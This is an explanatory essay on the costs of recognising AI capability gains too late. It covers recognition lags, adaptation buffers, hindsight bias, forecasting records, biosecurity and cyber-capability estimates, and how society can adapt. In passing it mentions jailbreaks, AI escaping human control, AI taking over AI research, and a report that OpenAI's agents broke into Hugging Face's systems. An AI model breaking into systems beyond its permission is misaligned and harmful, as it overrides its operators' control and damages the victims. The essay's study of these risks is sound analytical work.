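# What It Costs to Recognise Real AI Advances Too Late

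## What counts as recognising an AI advance too late

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes gain an ability months or years before the institutions that would have to respond accept that it is real. These institutions may be legislatures, schools, hospitals, research funders or the teams that defend computer networks. Until they accept the ability is real, they do not prepare for the harm it makes possible or benefit from it. The cost of recognising an advance too late is the harm that earlier acceptance would have prevented and the benefit it would have brought.

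A capability gain is a real increase in the tasks that AI systems can do, as opposed to a claim or demonstration that does not hold up. Real gains have come quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, states that leading general-purpose AI models (models such as GPT-4 that have many uses and can be built into many products) now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, leading models could do neither reliably. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

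It is hard to establish that a ministry or school was late. A critic has to decide when the institution should have known and describe what it would have done with the extra time, all while knowing the outcome. Many delays also have nothing to do with doubt. A ministry may accept the evidence but lack the money or legal power to act.

### Three lags and a buffer

Economists have long faced a similar problem with governments that respond late to a slump. In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the total delay into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of the need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He wanted automatic rules, such as taxes whose yield falls by itself when incomes fall, because they have no recognition lag, whereas officials who use their discretion must first notice the slump. He also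 thought that a central bank can buy securities promptly but that the effects probably take longest to arrive, while a spending programme is slow to start but then changes employment almost at once. He called much of this conjectural. Still, a measure that is quick to decide on may be slow to work, so whether it helps in time depends on the total delay.

For AI, the recognition lag is the time from the first sound public evidence of a capability gain until the institution that would have to act accepts that the gain is real. The decision lag runs from acceptance to a decision to act, and the implementation lag runs from that decision until it takes effect. Friedman counted printing new tax forms and briefing tax collectors under his second lag, but here that work is part of implementation. The recognition lag starts with public evidence because developers know things that outsiders do not.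 Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and a school is not late if it fails to recognise a capability that has not been shown publicly.

Suppose that in month 0 a university laboratory publishes a paper on a model that imitates a person's voice from a few seconds of recording, well enough to pass the voice check that banks use on the telephone. In month 5 a company sells the model as a dubbing product. In month 9 an independent testing body tries it against the checks of several real banks and gets through. The banking regulator doubts all this until month 14, when its technical staff accept that the voice check no longer works. In month 20 it orders the banks to add a different check from month 32. In month 24 somebody releases a free version of the model that runs on a laptop, and the fraud begins. The recognition lag,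 counted from the paper, is 14 months, the decision lag is 6 months and the implementation lag is 12 months. Customers are exposed to the fraud for 8 months, from month 24 to month 32.

The 24 months between the paper and the free version are an adaptation buffer. The term comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and means the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, including to people who would misuse it. Buffers exist because the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She concludes that governments cannot lock a fixed capability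 away indefinitely without very invasive controls, and should use the buffer to prepare.

With *R*, *D* and *I* for the three lags, *B* for the buffer, and *s* for any time between the first demonstration and the first sound evidence, the period of exposure is

exposure = *s* + *R* + *D* + *I* − *B*, or zero if that is negative.

In the invented case, taking the paper as sound evidence, this gives 0 + 14 + 6 + 12 − 24 = 8 months of exposure. Shortening any of the lags by a month removes a month of exposure, and so does lengthening the buffer by a month. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability or by forecasting it clearly before it arrives, for instance with trials that measure how far a model helps a novice towards making a biological weapon. Forecasting would in effect let recognition come before the event. Friedman had also noticed that possibility,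 but he advised against relying on it because he had a low opinion of the forecasters of his day.

Toner grants that the buffer may be too short for the work. It can also vanish if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger that AI systems escape human control.

### Which date is the advance?

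The exposure in the invented case lasted eight months. How many of those months can be blamed on the regulator's disbelief depends on which event counts as the advance. The table assumes that the regulator had accepted the capability at once, and it keeps the actual decision and implementation lags, which total 18 months.

| Event taken as the advance | Recognition lag | Month of protection after prompt acceptance | Compared with the free version (month 24) |
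|---|---|---|---|
| Paper (month 0) | 14 months | 18 | 6 months before |
| Product (month 5) | 9 months | 23 | 1 month before |
| Independent test (month 9) | 5 months | 27 | 3 months after |
| Mass use (month 24) | −10 months | 42 | 18 months after |

If the paper was sound evidence, disbelief accounts for all eight months of customers' exposure. If only the independent test was sound evidence, customers would have been exposed for three months even with prompt acceptance, so disbelief accounts for five. If mass use is the advance, the regulator was ten months early. The starting point also matters for real systems. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 dates from 2020 and ChatGPT from late 2022, so a school's lag changes by more than two years depending on which is chosen.

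Medicine has studied its own delays for decades but has not settled when to start and stop the clock. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that put numbers on the time from health research to its use, and few were comparable because they measured between different points. Three estimates came to 17 years, a figure people still repeat, but the match was a coincidence because each measured something different: the time from original research to use in practice, the time across four generations of cited papers in newborn care, and the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first estimate was a sum of averages from other studies, and allowing for the range in just one of those averages changed it to between 17 and 23 years.

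For AI, the natural point from which to measure lateness is the first sound public evidence, but it is hard to decide what counts as sound. A high score on a standard test is often the earliest evidence to appear. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a system does in real use. They cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A hospital therefore has reason to wait for evidence from wards. But an institution can always ask for one more test, and if it accepts only evidence from mass use, it cannot recognise an advance before the harm occurs. An independent test is usually the most defensible starting point, unless the original paper gave enough detail for the institution to check the result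 itself.

### Four tests for a charge of lateness

Before anyone can put a loss down to late recognition, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes.

1. Was the gain real?
2. Was the evidence available at the time?
3. Would an available action have helped?
4. Was disbelief what prevented it?

The first question is whether the advance was real, because doubt is often correct. People rarely tell stories about academies that rejected false reports. They remember the doubters who were wrong, such as the French Academy of Sciences, which denied in the late eighteenth century that stones fall from the sky.

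The question of evidence limits the critic to what a careful reader could have known at the time. The European Environment Agency took a similar approach in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of case studies on hazards such as asbestos. The agency asked its experts to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits. According to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an edie news article on the study, they were also to judge each case by the "spirit of the times". One sound warning is not enough to show that recognition came too late. If ten papers that looked equally convincing came out in the same year and nine failed to hold up, a regulator who acted on the tenth would have had to act on all ten, so the critic should also count the losses from acting on the other nine.

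An action counts as available if somebody could have taken it at the time with the powers and tools they had. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as steps that reduce the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given degree. Toner's examples include training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Where no such step exists, knowing about an advance early causes anxiety and prevents no harm.

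The question about disbelief separates the recognition lag from the other two. The examples in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary about whether governments would notice a conscious AI, are either failures to detect or failures to act. The failures to act would have turned out the same with more belief. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, because it understood the danger, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Researchers had long agreed that the technique was not ready for human embryos, but no binding rule stopped him.

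The failures to detect are harder to classify. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm stopped a tenth of the early internet within a day, but the commentary cites no earlier warning that anyone had ignored, so the worm may simply have been a surprise. The commentary attributes the slow response to Covid-19 in February 2020 partly to a failure to see that the virus had crossed a threshold and partly to genuine uncertainty about how it spread. Most real delays probably have mixed causes like this, and late recognition then accounts for only part of the loss.

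### What the extra months would have bought

Judging whether an action would have helped requires working out what would have happened if the institution had accepted the advance sooner. Six extra months are worth only the benefit of what somebody would have done in them, minus any harm from acting in haste.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a study of British research on heart disease, in which the health gains alone returned 9% a year on the money spent, assuming 17 years pass between research and benefit. A lag of 10 years would raise the return to 13%, and one of 25 years would cut it to 6%. This calculation changes only when the benefits arrive, although some of the seven years saved would have been spent establishing that a treatment is safe and works. For this reason, Morris and colleagues speak of optimising lags rather than abolishing them. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine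 application*, a paper from the first year of the pandemic, discusses how 17 years might become 17 months, and acknowledges that a crisis makes extraordinary speed possible and that there are reasons for the usual delay. A useful counterfactual therefore specifies which step would have gone faster and what, if anything, would have been lost.

An estimate of the cost of late recognition should not assume that an institution would have acted well if it had recognised the advance sooner. The regulator in the invented case might have used the extra time to ban the dubbing product, which would not have affected the free version.

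### Hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff was the first to measure this hindsight bias carefully, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students who were told no outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.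 The largest was for a British victory, which students rated 33.8% likely when told no outcome and 57.2% likely when told it had happened.

The outcome the students believed in also affected which facts they thought had mattered. Those who believed that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant. This finding is the most relevant to AI, because after a capability has arrived, the early paper that pointed to it looks like the important one and the others from the same month seem less important.

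In another experiment, Fischhoff told the students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This did not help much, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points, so they credited those students with foresight they did not have. His work grew partly out of Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In a later essay, *Hindsight bias*, he recalls her account of how critics blamed the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise.

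The effect is well known, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations; the other two, from 2024 and 2025, count as failures. Subtracting eleven points from every retrospective judgment would therefore be rash. The argument here requires only that the bias may be present and that, on Fischhoff's evidence, people who have it mostly do not notice it.

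Fischhoff himself allowed that some of what people learn from an outcome is legitimate. If a capability turned out to be real, that is good evidence on the first of the four questions. It is poor evidence on the second, whether a reader at the time had grounds to believe it, and hindsight bias consists largely in treating the answer to the first as an answer to the second. Memory cannot settle the second question either. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. A critic needs material from before the outcome, such as dated forecasts, minutes and reviews of the early papers.

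### Too late and too early

Late recognition can lead to harm that nobody prepared for, as with the bank customers, or to missed benefits, as when a hospital leaves a sound diagnostic tool unused. Missed benefits are harder to see, because the patients who would have gained do not know who they are.

Each has an opposite error. Premature alarm is warning about, or taking costly action over, a capability or harm that has not arrived or does not arrive as described. Premature adoption is using a tool before there is good evidence that it works. Medicine has been both too quick and too slow in treating heart attacks. Morris and colleagues report that doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked, while clot-dissolving drugs, which had good evidence, took six years to go from a review of that evidence to a standard recommendation.

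Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can act on thin evidence, which may produce ineffective or even harmful policy, or wait for strong evidence, which may leave society exposed. One example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve their systems by using more computing power when the system answers, so a threshold based on training alone may miss the gain. Whether early rules are therefore a mistake is a separate question, but the dilemma explains why an institution can have reasonable doubts and still turn out to have been wrong.

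The record used to judge late recognition contains few cases of unnecessary precaution. According to edie, the European agency looked for "false positives", cases where a precaution later proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include beside its 14 case studies, though it thought the Y2K computer bug might be worth examining later. Such cases may be rare. They may also be hard to identify, since a precaution that works and an unnecessary one can both end with no harm.

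## How far experts have underestimated AI progress

Dated forecasts are a good guide to what informed people expected of AI, because hindsight cannot change them. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has collected them from specialists and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as wars and elections. Both groups have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

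If experts tell a ministry it has five years to prepare for a capability that arrives in three months, the ministry will have done nothing by the time the adaptation buffer begins. The slow forecast is not itself a recognition lag, which starts only when there is sound public evidence.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table, based on the institute's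 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to this and to three other results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, gold level | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
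| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone would be weak evidence. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they probably share a cause, since language models improved faster than people expected. The early scores may also exaggerate the error, because a question about when something will happen can be scored early only if it happens early.

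Superforecasters were less accurate than specialists on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

### When AI matched the virologists

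*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI capability would arrive and how much danger it would bring. The experts included think-tank researchers and heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on the website Wish Pittsburgh.

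Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had gained some ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% without assuming any scenario and at 1.5% in that one. The superforecasters' estimates were similar.

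Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. That was two to four months after participants had answered, and more than five years earlier than most had forecast. AI systems also outperformed 94% of individual expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities, according to *AI and biological risk*, a summary of safety tests by AI companies and outside evaluators.

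Participants may have made some of their error by overrating the human team rather than underestimating the model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the research paper on the study, describes the comparison as a baselining study, meaning that it established how well the human teams performed. Participants therefore had to guess the team's score as well as the model's. They did not ignore evidence, because the result came out after they had answered. An official who still relied on "after 2030" in 2026 would not have had that excuse, because the result was already out.

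The experts also thought that safeguards would work. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The estimates apply to the influenza scenario, so they do not show how far the same measures would reduce the 1.5% risk in the virology-test scenario.

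Taken at face value, the 1.5% estimate means that o3's result added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. One reason to doubt this is that a forecaster told to assume that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 will probably also assume that it has improved at many other things, so some of the rise reflects those other abilities.

The second comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists at least four months after o3's result. The median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had already crossed the threshold that forecasters had expected to raise it to 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because the samples differed and the later question also counted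 outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. If these forecasters had not heard of the result, that was a recognition lag among experts. If they had heard of it but thought it mattered little, the earlier estimate of 1.5% was probably too high.

### Forecasts for 2026

Experts have also underestimated progress a year or less ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best model would do on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the hard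 part had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The result beat the forecast, but five problems are too few to show how much the model had improved.

Another round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest task length at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the growth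 that experts expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

The experts' forecast implies that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time would double about every seven months. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months for tasks that models complete half the time. If the 80% figure had grown at that rate, it would have reached nearly eight hours by the end of 2026. The post's writer also raised his expectations after two successive generations of models beat them. Forecasters who fully account for the evidence should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it, so repeated underestimates suggest that they are adjusting too little.

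The panel has raised its expectations somewhat. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who sits on the panel, judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months. AI researchers had underestimated it less. He thought heads of AI companies were the main group to have been too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics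 problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

The widest gap Todd reports is in mathematical research. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years, so the size of this error is provisional.

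Todd chose which forecasts to score, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2030. His ranking of the groups is therefore less reliable than the individual forecasts and results, which others can check.

### Forecasts that ran ahead, and the METR report

*AI 2027*, a scenario which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Todd cites the group's later assessment that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario was therefore too fast, but many forecasts that were too slow were further off. It underestimated revenue, however, projecting annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

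The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it only slightly earlier.

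On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence about how much AI was already helping to develop AI. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

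Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median date for an AI system able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. In his newsletter, thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that METR's estimates, if right, put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Within a year, the group had moved its forecast later because it doubted that AI would speed up AI research, then earlier again because of evidence that this was happening. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

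The evidence is weaker than the size of these revisions suggests. Infobae reports METR's warnings that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

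Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that forecasters should have changed their forecasts sooner. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a company's statement about its own progress is weak evidence, especially when the company is preparing to sell shares. It was reasonable for forecasters to wait for an outside check, which delayed them by about six weeks. Mowshowitz also warned against overreacting, and put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

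### Why capability forecasts and impact forecasts miss in different directions

Forecasters who underrated AI on the virology test overrated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict the results of a trial, published in 2026, in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Virologists had expected 40%, and superforecasters came closest with 16%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, also overrated its practical effect in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists.

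Forecasts of test scores are too low partly because progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

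Percentage scores also make early progress look smaller than it is. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems in a test and its odds of success double every few months. Its scores will be roughly 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40 and 57%. The first three doublings add 12 points and the next three add 43, so extending the early scores in a straight line gives a forecast that is far too low.

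AI's practical effects depend on more than its test scores. Tests favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, but real work often has other requirements. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites METR's finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass one test's automatic checks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Physical work adds further obstacles, and in the 2022 tournament the forecasters who underrated AI were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

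Some economic forecasts have been too low, however. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue and the share of tasks both measure how much people use AI, which can grow soon after a model improves, while output and employment depend on what that use achieves across the whole economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds that they have been right so far.

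## How lost preparation time becomes damage

When forecasts predict that an advance will come later than it does, institutions have less time to prepare than they expected. The damage depends mainly on how soon the capability spreads and how fast the harm grows afterwards.

### When late recognition costs nothing

Under the exposure formula, people are exposed for the sum of the three lags minus the adaptation buffer, provided that the first demonstration is also sound evidence.

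In a hypothetical case, a regulator takes 3 months to accept that an AI capability is real, 5 to decide how to respond and 6 to carry out the response. The capability becomes widely available after 6 months, but protection takes 14, so people are exposed for 8 months. If the regulator had accepted the capability at once, people would still have been exposed for 5 months. The table shows how the length of exposure changes with the buffer, which is the time before the capability becomes widely available.

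| Buffer | Exposed time | Exposed time with no recognition lag | Exposure due to late recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 14 months or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the buffer is 14 months or more, the regulator does no harm by being slow to accept the capability, and the extra evidence it gathers may lead to a better rule. Every month of recognition lag adds a full month of exposure when the buffer is 11 months or less.

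The terms in the formula can affect one another. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that a lull in AI progress would make policymakers complacent and distrustful of those who had warned them. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during the lull, so progress could be faster than before when it resumed. The recognition lag would then be longest when policymakers had the least time to prepare. Progress has sped up since he wrote, so the lull remains hypothetical. He advised giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, which would shorten the recognition lag at any pace of progress.

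### How long the buffer is

The best measurements of the buffer concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

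The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one hacking skill. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks.

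In the invented case, a buffer of 6 to 10 months leaves 4 to 8 months of exposure, while a buffer of 4 to 7 months leaves 7 to 10. The shorter buffer adds two or three months of exposure, about as much as the regulator's whole recognition lag.

Later estimates are similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that an open model could now build complete attacks on software by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, but a separate estimate from the research group Epoch AI is close to theirs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a combined index of hacking tests. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since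 January 2026.

The gap between two release dates only approximates the buffer. It leaves out the time a company spends testing a model privately before release. It also relies on a single arrival date for each capability, whereas a weaker model may have the capability unreliably at first. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and in a real one each failed attempt might raise an alarm.

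Developers can also lengthen the buffer on purpose. Moonshot said it had removed material on hacking from the training data of its next model, K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Nobody has verified these figures independently, and even the restricted model outperformed its predecessor.

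### Using the buffer

Toner developed the idea of the buffer in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a model's parameters and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that each measure might have a place, but she thinks it is a mistake to try to stop dangerous models from spreading indefinitely.

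Her reason is that any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in a large plot of land are enough. Inspectors would then have to watch every landowner. Governments can still monitor the strongest systems at any given time, because only a few companies can afford to build them.

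Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of power and water systems, build new AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity and offers the list only as a sketch.

Defenders still need to prepare even if they have better models than attackers because the strongest models are closed. Toner thinks that defenders will have this advantage in some cases, but that somebody still has to turn the better model into a defence and install it. Some organisations can do that much faster than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an argument by Papadatos, a critic of open release, that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The same article notes that Hugging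 Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Open models thus help some defenders too, particularly those who can put a new model to work within days.

By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) inferred that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

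Bernardi and colleagues describe the points at which society can still step in. They trace a chain of five stages:

1. Somebody develops a capability.
2. It spreads to many users.
3. Somebody uses it in a way that could do harm.
4. The use causes a first harm.
5. That harm leads to wider damage.

In one example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's systems and sells what he finds to a foreign state, which uses it to copy a weapon. Companies and governments can intervene before the misuse by limiting what a model can do or who can have it, though these limits also block useful work. Adaptation applies to the later stages and takes three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details off the web. Defence makes the harmful use fail, for instance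 by training staff to spot false emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after the criminal has succeeded, for instance through false documents the company had already placed on its servers.

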